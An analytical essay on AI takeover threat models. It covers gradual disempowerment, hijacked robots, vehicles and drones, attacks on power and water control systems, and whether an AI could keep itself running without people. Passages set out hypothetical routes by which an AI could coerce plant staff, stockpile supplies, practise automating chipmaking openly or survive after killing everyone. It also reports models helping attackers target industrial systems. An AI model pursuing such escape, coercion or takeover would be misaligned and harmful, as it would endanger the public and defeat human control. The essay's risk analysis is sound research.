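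Employers have already used workplace technology to make it harder for workers to organise. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. The tactics it identifies include watching workers, keeping them apart and finding replacements for strikers. Reiber helped to organise the Boston University campaign, and the researchers did not look for the employers' side, so the study is better evidence of what the technology can do than of how often employers use it this way.

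*Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025) describes how Amazon turned the software that managed daily work at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, against a union drive. Some of the pressure was gentle. Reiber and colleagues recount that an automated system had been denying workers the adjustments they needed, and Amazon then switched to human reviewers in a way that made a union less appealing. Amazon's interest in unions extended well beyond this warehouse. The American Prospect (2025) quotes a company document about a tool that combined around 40 data sets, many of them related to unions. Workers in Bessemer voted against the union by more than two to one in 2021, though labour officials later ordered a new vote because Amazon had interfered.

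A year after that defeat, Amazon workers on Staten Island voted to unionise, and so have workers at hundreds of Starbucks cafés. Reiber and colleagues also cite research on platform workers who used WhatsApp to organise despite having no shared workplace. So algorithmic management makes organising harder but doesn't prevent it. However, these workers had phones their employers didn't control and labour laws they could appeal to, and people in the scenario Cotra describes might have neither.

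### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit's treat people as onlookers. He says they include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the resistance that could slow or reverse the process. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He adds that many people displaced by AI are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

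Workers' resistance to automation has had mixed results. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and textile machinery kept spreading. The Swing rioters did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. Hollywood writers, whose work required no physical skill, won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after striking for 148 days, which shows that resistance can succeed even where robots are irrelevant.

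Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it. These people may include the workers with the most bargaining power. An electrician who earns a high wage building data centres could delay one by refusing to work, but the wage is a good reason not to.

Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the capital, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would shift the burden onto the state, which would have less reason to serve its citizens. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. Most people own little capital, so owning it would do little to protect their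 influence.

According to the same critique, it is unclear how the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted. These leaders could see the danger coming and agree to avoid it. The critique's guess is that disempowerment of all humans under those conditions is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Control by a small elite might be terrible for everyone else, but humans would not have lost control to AI.

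One possible reply is that leaders can keep their titles after losing their power, as British monarchs have. Officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them. But the monarchy is a poor example of people giving up control without noticing, because Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649.

The critique's last objection is that if disempowerment is gradual, people can deal with problems as they appear and use AI to help. Weak robots strengthen this objection by keeping institutions dependent on people for longer. Governments have started to respond, at least in the workplace. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, reports that California recently passed four laws on automation in labour and that the EU will require human oversight of algorithmic management from December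 2027.

Laws like these do little about a cabinet or company board that stops questioning its own AI system. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the economy might look healthy while people lose their influence over it, and that countries that limit AI could fall behind those that don't. They also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. After twenty years, a country whose robots were still too clumsy to do electricians' work would have plenty of experienced electricians, but might have few people who could run a ministry or plan a power grid without AI.

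## Infrastructure, vehicles, factories and drones that already exist

An AI system without a body might take over machines that people have already built and connected to a network. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises this possibility in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. He calls their lack of bodies the best possible counterargument, but replies that they could take control of existing robots such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build their own robots. He also doubts that they would need a physical presence, since people already do plenty of things on behalf of others they have never met.

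Amodei's brief reply does not distinguish between stopping a machine and running it. An intruder may need to get only one harmful command through to shut down a waterworks. To keep it supplying a city, the intruder would have to deal with every burst pipe and late delivery for as long as the city needs water, while the staff try to take the plant back. Most of the evidence that software can take over machinery concerns stopping it.

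### Counting the robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper published a few months before Amodei's essay, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examined the hijacking of robots. They used market data to add up the world's mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, and found that the total is far larger than the US government's combined civilian and military workforce. They mainly fear that these machines could be "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker.

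The comparison with the federal workforce is a poor measure of what an attacker could do. It is meant to show that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who protect people from them, but the robot total combines cars with warehouse carts, which can do little outside a warehouse, and with small drones that have to land within half an hour or so. An attacker would also need a way to break into each make of machine. It would be more useful to know how many robots share the same software and what each one can physically do.

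Vermeer and colleagues assume that the attacker has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and uses it to break into many robots at once. The attacker could be a lone criminal, an organised group, a hostile state or a misaligned AI system acting for itself. The paper takes no position on when AGI will arrive and leaves out robots that a hostile country builds for its own armed forces. The harms it lists range from stalking one person to an insurgency or general warfare. A long campaign would need people or other robots to charge and repair the hijacked ones, but the paper does not discuss who would do this. It makes a stronger case that hijacked robots could cause great damage than that an AI system could use them to hold power.

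The safeguards in the paper come in three layers: safe design, security rules, and laws that can go as far as bans. Under the examples it gives, robots would

- accept software updates only while parked and plugged into an authorised charging station
- ignore wireless signals from anyone except authorised controllers
- have limits on their speed, reach and strength
- respond to radio signals that keep them away from sensitive sites or shut them down safely
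- use narrow AI in their controllers instead of AGI.

Attackers could exploit some of these measures. If an attacker corrupted the manufacturer's update, the authorised charging stations would deliver it to every robot. Anyone who stole the access codes for a remote shutdown signal could stop a whole fleet. Limits built into the hardware are more dependable, because no command can add an arm to a vacuum cleaner or make a weak motor strong. Vermeer and colleagues recommend specialised robots for this reason, though they admit that few restrictions would have no economic cost. The robotics industry is moving in the other direction, towards humanoids and general-purpose models that can control many kinds of robot.

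### Power and water

Power stations, waterworks and pipelines use *industrial control systems*, computers that read sensors and send commands to *actuators*, which are devices such as pumps, valves and switches that turn a signal into physical action. Someone who gets into the network might be able to operate the actuators, falsify the readings on the operators' screens or lock the operators out. But they could not replace a failed transformer or unload a delivery of chemicals, and in many plants they could not stop an operator from turning a valve by hand.

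In July 2026, hackers whom officials suspect of links to Iran attacked water systems across the United States. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, counted more than 100 targets that month (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*), and at least 12 states reported attacks (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). The country has 152,000 public water systems (CBS News, *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*), so the known targets were roughly one in 1,500.

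The same group may have attacked a British power plant around that time. The plant was a small generator and was down for four days, according to the Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that the attack did not affect Britain's wider power supply. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline was much more disruptive, leading to fuel shortages and a state of emergency affecting 17 states, according to TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege*. The table compares these attacks with three others.

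| Target | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity for up to six hours | Crews drove to substations and restored power by hand |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, May 2021 | Criminals locked business computers, and the company stopped the pipeline as a precaution | The company restarted it after six days |
| Dam at Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | Intruders opened a valve for about four hours | Staff noticed and closed it |
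| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Grid operators lost remote contact with about 30 sites | The sites kept generating while engineers dealt with damaged equipment |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Water pressure changed in some towns | Some utilities ran their systems by hand |
| British generator, July 2026 | The plant shut down | It returned to service after four days |

None of these intruders kept the equipment running for their own purposes. They probably never wanted to, so these cases are not evidence that a more capable intruder would fail to do so. Ukraine's crews restored power within hours because the substations still had switches that people could work by hand, and staff who knew how to use them. The power companies had to operate partly by hand for months while they repaired their control systems.

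Many other operators do not know whether they could do the same. The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, asked 696 people who work in industrial security whether their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% said yes, 34% said partially and 40% did not know. In a separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue if the company's office network were fully compromised. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS did not say how many executives responded. Seven security vendors also sponsored the research. The executives' confidence does not seem to come from practice, since only 58% of their programmes require plant managers and frontline operators to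 take part in drills.

How quickly people can switch to manual control also depends on when they notice the attack. An operator who can close a valve in a minute may leave it open all day if the screen shows it as shut. In the SANS survey, organisations detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. Fewer than 10% of industrial networks have any monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, and 30% of the cases that the security company Dragos handled in 2025 began with a hunch that something was wrong.

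Recovery can then take much longer than switching to manual control. In the survey, 31% of ransomware incidents caused outages of eight to 30 days, and another 11% caused outages of one to three months. An AI system that attacked many plants at once might also overwhelm the engineers who travel between sites to repair them.

Other answers in the survey suggest that an intruder would find it hard to run a plant. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk, and 58% said they would have to shut down or would be unable to operate within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared. An AI system that seized a plant and drove away its staff and suppliers would have the same problems, unless it already had the experienced employees' knowledge and could get parts elsewhere.

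Operating the controls might be the easy part of taking over existing infrastructure. In 2018 Google let an AI system directly adjust the cooling in several of its data centres, and reported average energy savings of around 30%. Operators could take back control at any time, and people still maintained the fans and pumps. A capable system could probably run a plant well as long as nothing broke and nobody took back control.

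An AI system might also make people run a plant by threatening to disrupt it. If it could cut off a city's electricity, for example, it might demand that the utility's staff keep its servers supplied. The system would then not need robots for the physical work, but the threat would reveal its access to the authorities, who could disconnect the controls, switch to manual operation where possible and search for the intruder. The threat would work best against a plant that people could not run by hand, and the SANS results suggest that there may be many such plants.

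### What AI adds to an attack

Attackers have often been able to reach industrial equipment without knowing how to damage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that this knowledge determines whether an attack is a nuisance or a serious loss. An intruder at an Israeli food producer understood refrigeration well enough to destroy the company's compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a programming error before it could do anything.

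AI can supply some of the missing knowledge. ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) describes an unknown intruder who used Claude and GPT models to attack Mexican government organisations, including Monterrey's water utility, between December 2025 and February 2026. The intruder was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target. The intruder then told Claude to attack the gateway, but the attack failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever saw anything behind the gateway. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (2026) and partner agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to study industrial controllers across several sectors.

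*CritBench*, published in April 2026, tested models directly on 81 tasks involving the digital systems in electrical substations. The models, which are now several months old, knew the technical standards and could reliably interpret a fixed description of a network, but did worse when they had to carry out several steps and keep track of how the system was changing.

In October the security company Frenos published tests of ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 18 to 32% of attempts, and the best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36%. Frenos did not name the models, and it gave them information about their targets. One of its founders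 thinks better supporting software would have raised the scores.

A plan still has to work on real equipment, which may differ from its documentation. Even an unsuccessful attack can disrupt industrial systems, because they can be very sensitive to unexpected commands. This sensitivity makes damage even easier to cause, but it would make things harder for an AI system trying to keep the plant running.

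Neither *CritBench* nor Frenos tested whether a model could keep a plant running. Such a test might have the model run a simulated waterworks for a month, with leaking pumps, late deliveries and staff who might refuse its instructions. The closest real trial is a much simpler one at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where the AI manager sometimes failed to order bread even though the staff cooperated.

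### Vehicles

Carmakers can already change the behaviour of many vehicles at once with a remote software update. In December 2023, Tesla used one to correct a problem with the driver-assistance software in about two million cars it had recalled in the United States. An attacker who controlled such an update could reach the same cars, so the scenario in the RAND paper is more plausible for cars than for robots from many small manufacturers.

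Once attackers have access, their options depend on the vehicle. In 2015 two researchers used the internet to cut the power of a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025 Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, tested a Chinese-made electric bus and found that the manufacturer could in theory stop it over the mobile network. Removing the bus's SIM card would cut the connection. Stopping a vehicle is much simpler than driving it through traffic, which also requires suitable cameras, software, and control of the steering and brakes.

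Driverless taxis have all of these, so an intruder with enough access could send them somewhere as well as stop them. Even stationary cars can cause a good deal of disruption, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked traffic, though nobody had attacked them. A driver can usually brake or steer within seconds, but an empty car relies on its operator to order it to stop. If the operator has lost control of the network, police and recovery crews have to deal with the cars one at a time, which could take hours or days for a large fleet.

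A hijacked electric taxi would run for a few hours before somebody had to charge it. Depot workers plug in the cars, clean their sensors and change their tyres. A fleet that blocked a city's roads in the morning could be mostly useless by the next day unless depot workers kept helping. Lorries would be more useful to an AI system trying to run an economy, because they carry food, fuel and spare parts. But nearly all have human drivers, and people generally load and unload even the driverless ones.

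### Factories and laboratories

A *lights-out* factory can run with nobody on the production floor. The best-known example belongs to Fanuc, a Japanese company that has used robots to make other robots since 2001. Its machines can reportedly work unsupervised for up to 30 days, but Fanuc also employs roughly 10,000 people, who design the products, maintain the equipment and deal with suppliers and customers.

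Staffing figures for these factories depend on who is counted. A popular account of Philips' shaver factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, lists 128 robots and nine workers, who check quality at the end of the line. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the factory had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China. Neither figure includes suppliers' employees or visiting repair specialists. Factories can also automate too much. Elon Musk wrote that "humans are underrated" and blamed excessive automation after Tesla struggled to build enough Model 3 cars in 2018.

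With access to a factory's network, an AI system could stop production, spoil the products or make more of what the line already makes. Making something different would usually require somebody to fit new tools and bring in other materials. The system might do better to order from a contract manufacturer, which makes parts from a customer's drawings, because the factory's staff and suppliers would help a paying customer, and the system wouldn't have to work against them as a hijacker would. Amodei includes ordering materials among the abilities of the AI system he imagines.

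Workers can stop most factory machines in seconds with an emergency button, which normally works independently of the main control software. If the factory is empty at night, someone may have to drive there first. Resuming production by hand is harder. When ransomware hit the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants kept running with manual methods and paper records, with help from retired employees. But few people could make microchips or shavers by hand at a useful rate, so in a highly automated factory, manual control mostly means turning the machines off.

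Automated laboratories interest AI developers because a model can design experiments and learn from the results. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, although other chemists disputed whether any were new. In a larger project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described in February 2026, GPT-5 designed more than 30,000 reaction mixtures for producing a protein, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the cost of production fell by 40%. People still had to handle the reagents and help improve the procedures.

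A system with access to such a laboratory could run experiments, but only with the installed instruments and the materials staff had loaded. It would still need people to restock the shelves and clear jams. Staff could stop the machines immediately, but only if they realised that their employer or customer had not approved the experiment. That would be harder to notice than a loss of pressure at a waterworks, which soon becomes obvious to everybody.

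### Drones and their crews

Amodei worries that swarms of millions or billions of AI-controlled armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. He acknowledges that most drones in use in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.

Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from the onboard camera, and most make only one flight. A growing number have software that steers the drone for the last part of the flight, after the pilot has chosen a target. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that this software could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, mainly because jamming the pilot's signal no longer stops the drone.

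The software replaces the pilot for the last few hundred metres, but people still have to take the drone to the front, charge its battery, fit the explosive and launch it. A typical team has a pilot, a second person who flies a reconnaissance drone, and one or two others who prepare the equipment and drive. In June 2025, when Ukraine used 117 drones hidden in lorries to attack Russian air bases, President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot and preparations took about 18 months. Large drones are reusable but need even more support. The US Air Force estimated in 2011 that keeping one Predator in the air around the clock took 168 people, including mechanics and intelligence analysts.

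Better autonomy could remove most of the pilots from these totals. Commercial docking stations can already launch, land and recharge small unarmed drones without anyone present. Loading weapons and repairing damage are harder to automate because the work varies more and mistakes can kill people nearby.

### Hijacked weapons and delegated ones

It would be difficult for an AI system to hijack large numbers of Ukraine's drones. Most have no internet connection in flight. Pilots control them by radio or through a long optical fibre that nobody can jam from a distance. An attacker might corrupt the software before delivery or get into a military command network, but a drone can't be used as a weapon until a crew unpacks it, charges its battery and attaches an explosive. If the crews noticed a problem, they could stop launching at once, and small drones already in the air would come down within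 about half an hour. A hijacker could do terrible harm with the drones already armed, but would need the crews to prepare more.

The difficulty disappears if a government gives an AI system command of its forces. The government then supplies the drones, the factories and the crews, who have good reason to think their orders are legitimate. The RAND paper leaves this case out because it considers only robots that an attacker takes over, but this case may matter more for lasting loss of control.

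Amodei mainly worries that too few people would have their "fingers on the button" of automated forces. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he fears that leaders with such forces would no longer need soldiers who might refuse their orders. If those leaders let AI systems choose targets and plan operations, they might lose control of the army themselves.

Drone crews could refuse orders, as the Philippine troops did in 1986. But unlike a soldier facing a crowd, someone who changes batteries 20 kilometres from the target may not know whom the drone will attack. As autonomy improved, armies would also need smaller crews, so fewer people could refuse. The people who do the physical work of running the drones have some power to stop them, provided they find out what the drones are for.

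Governments have not settled how much they will delegate to AI. US policy requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. In early 2026 the Defense Department insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons. A government can look for another supplier if one objects to a military use.

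People could take command back fairly quickly if officers could still reach the crews by telephone or in person, and if the crews knew whom to obey. Taking it back would be much slower if the AI system also managed the communications, or if an enemy's drones were attacking. A government at war might decide that it could not risk switching off its own forces for a day, in which case its control would be weak even though every drone had an off switch.

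### Holding ground or denying it

Drones are very good at keeping people out of a place, but infantry can still get through. Along the front in Ukraine, drones have made a strip many kilometres wide so dangerous that soldiers on both sides avoid using vehicles and stay hidden for long periods. Yet in autumn 2025, Russian soldiers entered the city of Pokrovsk on foot, often in groups of two or three, while Ukrainian drones were watching the approaches.

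Ground robots have begun to do some of the infantry's work. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that unmanned machines had captured a Russian position without infantry. In both cases people operated the machines remotely, and the positions were small.

Another Ukrainian unit kept a robot with a machine gun at a front-line position for about 45 days. This weakens the claim that only infantry can hold a position, but the robot still depended on soldiers, who by the unit's account had to maintain and rearm it every 48 hours.

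Governing a town involves far more tasks than holding a trench. Somebody has to search buildings, arrest people without killing them, repair the water pipes and keep the shops supplied. Drones could frighten residents into doing much of this, but an occupier that relied entirely on threats would have to detect sabotage and poor work, and killing skilled workers would leave fewer people able to do the work.

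If an AI system only had to protect a data centre rather than govern a town, however, keeping everyone else away might be enough for a while. Keeping 20 small drones in the air at all times, each able to fly for half an hour, would take 960 battery changes or recharges a day. Docking stations could handle that, but the system would still need a supply of spare parts and weapons. Its opponents could also cut the power lines and stop deliveries from outside the drones' range, then wait for the site's fuel to run out.

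## The human work that keeps AI systems running

A data centre that keeps everyone out still needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and, every few years, new chips. People do most of the work of supplying these things. An AI system that killed people would have to replace their work or shut down, and this dependence may be the best protection people have against extinction. The strength of that protection depends on how soon the system would fail without people and whether it could force them to keep working.

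### From the server hall to the mine

A large data centre has few permanent staff for its size, often no more than a few hundred, but its equipment breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software dealt with nearly all of these interruptions by restarting the work on healthy chips. Technicians replace the broken chips and maintain the pumps and pipes of the cooling system, without which the chips would overheat within minutes.

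Supplying the electricity takes far more people. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy workers worldwide in *World Energy Employment 2025*, but that includes people who make vehicles and people who save energy in buildings. The more relevant number is the 22.6 million of them who generate, transmit, distribute and store electricity, as reported in Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. More than half of all energy workers have technical jobs such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker. These jobs are mostly manual, and the IEA finds that companies' current uses of AI do little to reduce the number of people needed for them. The nuclear industry risks losing know-how even without a catastrophe, because 1.7 of its workers are approaching retirement for every young person who joins.

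Building new sites requires another large workforce. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, which models the demand for skilled trades in the United States, assumes about five person-years of work for each megawatt of data centre and six for each megawatt of power generation. At those rates, a one-gigawatt data centre and the power stations to supply it would take 11,000 person-years. Apprentices train for four or five years and learn to recognise hazards largely by watching older colleagues. An AI system could survive for a long time without new buildings, but it would need them to grow.

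One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips and has more than 80,000 employees. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in its factories. He thinks people are there mainly because machines break, sometimes in the middle of the night, and fixing them requires very specific knowledge.

TSMC's factory in Arizona is a fair test of how hard it is to transfer chipmaking knowledge. The company announced the factory in 2020, flew American engineers to Taiwan for training and sent experienced Taiwanese workers to Arizona. It still postponed production by about a year, citing a shortage of people skilled enough to install the equipment. In late 2024 an executive reported that the factory's share of usable chips was slightly higher than at similar factories in Taiwan. The company could therefore transfer the knowledge within a few years, but only with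 experts there to teach it. An AI system that had killed the experts would have to work out for itself whatever it hadn't already learned.

TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML has more than 40,000 employees and about 5,000 suppliers. Each of its most advanced machines has over 100,000 parts. ASML keeps its own engineers at customers' factories to service these machines, and a chip factory would need those engineers even if it never bought another machine.

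Chip production also depends on mining. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made from very pure quartz, much of which comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024. They began to reopen within weeks, and chipmakers had enough material in stock to continue until then. A short interruption at one step may therefore do little harm, but a permanent one would eventually stop every later step.

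It is hard to say where this supply chain ends, because the miners need food and the lorries need tyres. In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier told Cotra that she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain and record which jobs people do and which ones machines do. She wants the map to show, among other things, how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems.

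### How long the chips would last

GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. If every chip lasted exactly six years and their ages were evenly spread, a sixth of the original chips would fail each year after deliveries stopped. Half would be gone after three years and all of them after six.

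The real stock is younger than that, because companies have been buying more chips every year. If the number they install had doubled annually, most chips would be new when deliveries stopped, and half would still be working five years later:

| Years without new chips | Still working if ages are evenly spread | Still working if installations had doubled every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 98% |
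| 2 | 67% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 33% | 76% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Chips fail at different ages, not all at six years. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but an AI system with no supplier would keep the old ones. However, heavy use wears chips out. About 220 of the interruptions in Meta's training run came from faults in the chips or their memory, a rate equivalent to roughly 9% of the chips a year. If every such fault were permanent, half the chips would be gone in about seven years.

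An AI system that lost half its chips could keep going by running fewer copies of itself or running them more slowly. It might also have spare chips in storage, where they would hardly wear. A chip shortage would take several years to become serious, which might give a capable system enough time to respond.

### Why the power would probably fail first

The supply of electricity to a grid has to match demand from moment to moment. During a winter storm in February 2021, power stations in Texas could not generate enough, and the grid's operators had to cut off customers to reduce demand (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). If nobody intervenes in time, protective devices disconnect power stations and lines to save them from damage. This puts more strain on those still connected, and the failure can spread across a continent.

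Nobody has abandoned a national grid to see what happens. The most detailed estimate comes from a newspaper-style advice column, in which a reader asked about an invasion of the undead. Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, answered from many months' experience in power station control rooms, after asking other specialists about gas and nuclear plants:

| Type of power station | How long it might run with nobody there | What would probably stop it |
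|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Nobody answers critical alarms, which come every one to three hours, or refills the coal bunkers |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | The pipeline loses pressure, or the more complex turbines need attention |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | The plant needs a response from an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment fails |

The grid would fail sooner than many of the power plants connected to it. Una guesses that blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be without power within 24. In the blackout of August 2003, the grid lost more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even though people were working to save it. They kept a large section of western New York running and later used it to restart the rest.

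The column is more than 20 years old. Coal then generated half of US electricity and now generates less than a fifth, so the details are out of date. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicts that fossil-fuel power stations would shut down within 24 hours. It reports that most diesel generators would last no more than a day or two without someone to refuel them and check the oil, but that a small local grid with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls might run for days, weeks or possibly years.

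All these estimates assume empty control rooms, but an AI system that had planned for people's disappearance might be running the controls. It could respond to alarms, cut off cities that no longer needed power, and divide the grid into small sections so that a failure in one did not bring down the others. Una also considers a case in which human operators have time to prepare in this way. In that case, coal stations have 45 to 60 days of fuel, which operators could stretch to six months by generating less, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more. Hydroelectric plants could continue until an essential part failed.

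An AI system that acted without preparation would therefore probably lose most of its electricity within days, years before its chips wore out. One that had prepared might keep a data centre beside a dam running for much longer, but it would still need a person or a machine to replace a burnt-out transformer or lift a fallen tree off the power line.

### The case that killing everyone would be suicide

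Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI system would be at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone fell over dead in a world like today's, nobody would run the power stations or make new chips, and the AI system would soon stop too. A system with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it would have good reason to keep people alive.

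AI Impacts accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system might work out how to do everything itself, but says the system could not be confident of this without practice. Robots with hands as good as ours would not be enough, because most people have such hands and still cannot do most skilled jobs. Without humans, the system's future would depend on skills it had never tested. That risk gives a careful system a reason to wait, but it does not protect us from one that overestimated its abilities, killed everyone and then failed.

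The system could also practise first. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, since it is easier to tell whether an AI system is making chips than whether it is lying about its goals. But the system could practise openly. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because this would be faster and cheaper. People would then see AI systems learning to run a chip factory as good business. AI Impacts recognises a version of this danger and warns against asking an AI system to show that it can rebuild itself.

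An AI system could also force specialists to work until it had learned what they knew. AI Impacts replies that the system would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries, and that this is much harder than persuading a few people it has picked. The Soviet Union did something similar on a smaller scale in October 1946, when it moved more than 2,000 German specialists and their families east in a single operation. Many of the specialists spent years working on rockets and aircraft. But the Soviet Union had an army in Germany to collect them, and an AI system would need comparable power before it could use this method.

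Stockpiles would help an AI system keep running for a while. Ordering extra chips, transformers and fuel would look normal for a company that runs data centres, and each year's supply would give the system another year to learn how to make more. But someone would still have to install the parts, and the system would stop running when the supplies ran out unless it could produce more by then.

Finally, the system might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts concedes that the argument has no force in that case, but adds that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. AI Impacts still doesn't dismiss the possibility, because some people commit murder and then suicide.

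One reader objected that the essay never seriously considers how the AI system might solve the problem, and so overlooks partial solutions. The reader agreed that the system would need people for some length of time, and thought the interesting question was how long. The essay makes a good case that the system would have to prepare, but says little about how long that would take.

### Two robots and a solar panel

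Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks an AI system could need surprisingly little to keep itself running. He imagines that everyone has died and one AI system remains, as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new chip runs another copy of the system. The robots also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair broken ones. Solar panels last about 30 years, and Byrnes says GPUs can last for decades if kept cool and free of dust.

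Byrnes grants that the copies would need a long time to rebuild the semiconductor industry, but he thinks they would have that time. They could also choose a simpler industry than ours. For example, factories could draw chip patterns with beams of electrons, using machines that are far easier to build than ASML's but extremely slow. An AI system with no competitors could make up for the slowness by filling square kilometres of warehouse with millions of these machines, which no company would do.

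His opponent objected that robots and chips depend on modern industry and would break down within weeks or months without it, because the power stations would stop. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Home solar systems often switch off when the grid fails, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and common parts. The opponent had missed that the system did not need the grid, and he then agreed that it could rebuild "painfully and slowly". He had earlier suggested that AI systems that took over before automating the economy might need 300 to 3,000 years.

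One chip and one solar panel would not be enough to run today's models. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, while a home solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over a day and a night, so each chip would need about nine panels as well as batteries. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need 13 of these chips just to fit in memory. Byrnes expects future systems to need much less computing power. Even if he is wrong, 13 chips would need only a little over a hundred panels, fewer than a small solar farm has.

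The robots are a bigger problem. Byrnes points out that students have built fingerless robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, but people operated them by remote control. AI systems would have to learn to operate them equally well. The robot population would also grow only if the average robot helped make more than one replacement before it wore out, so Lee's doubts about durability apply even if spare parts were plentiful and free. The parts would also deteriorate, since batteries decay in storage and rain gets into unrepaired warehouses.

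Byrnes's scenario is good evidence that intelligent systems could have a chance of surviving without preserving the whole modern economy. It is weaker evidence that a system would choose this path. With two robots and no grid, one fire or flood in the first months could end the project. A system that was able to wait would have much better odds if it let people build it a million robots first. The scenario also starts with everyone dead. If a few thousand people were still alive, some of them might find the solar farm and shut it down.

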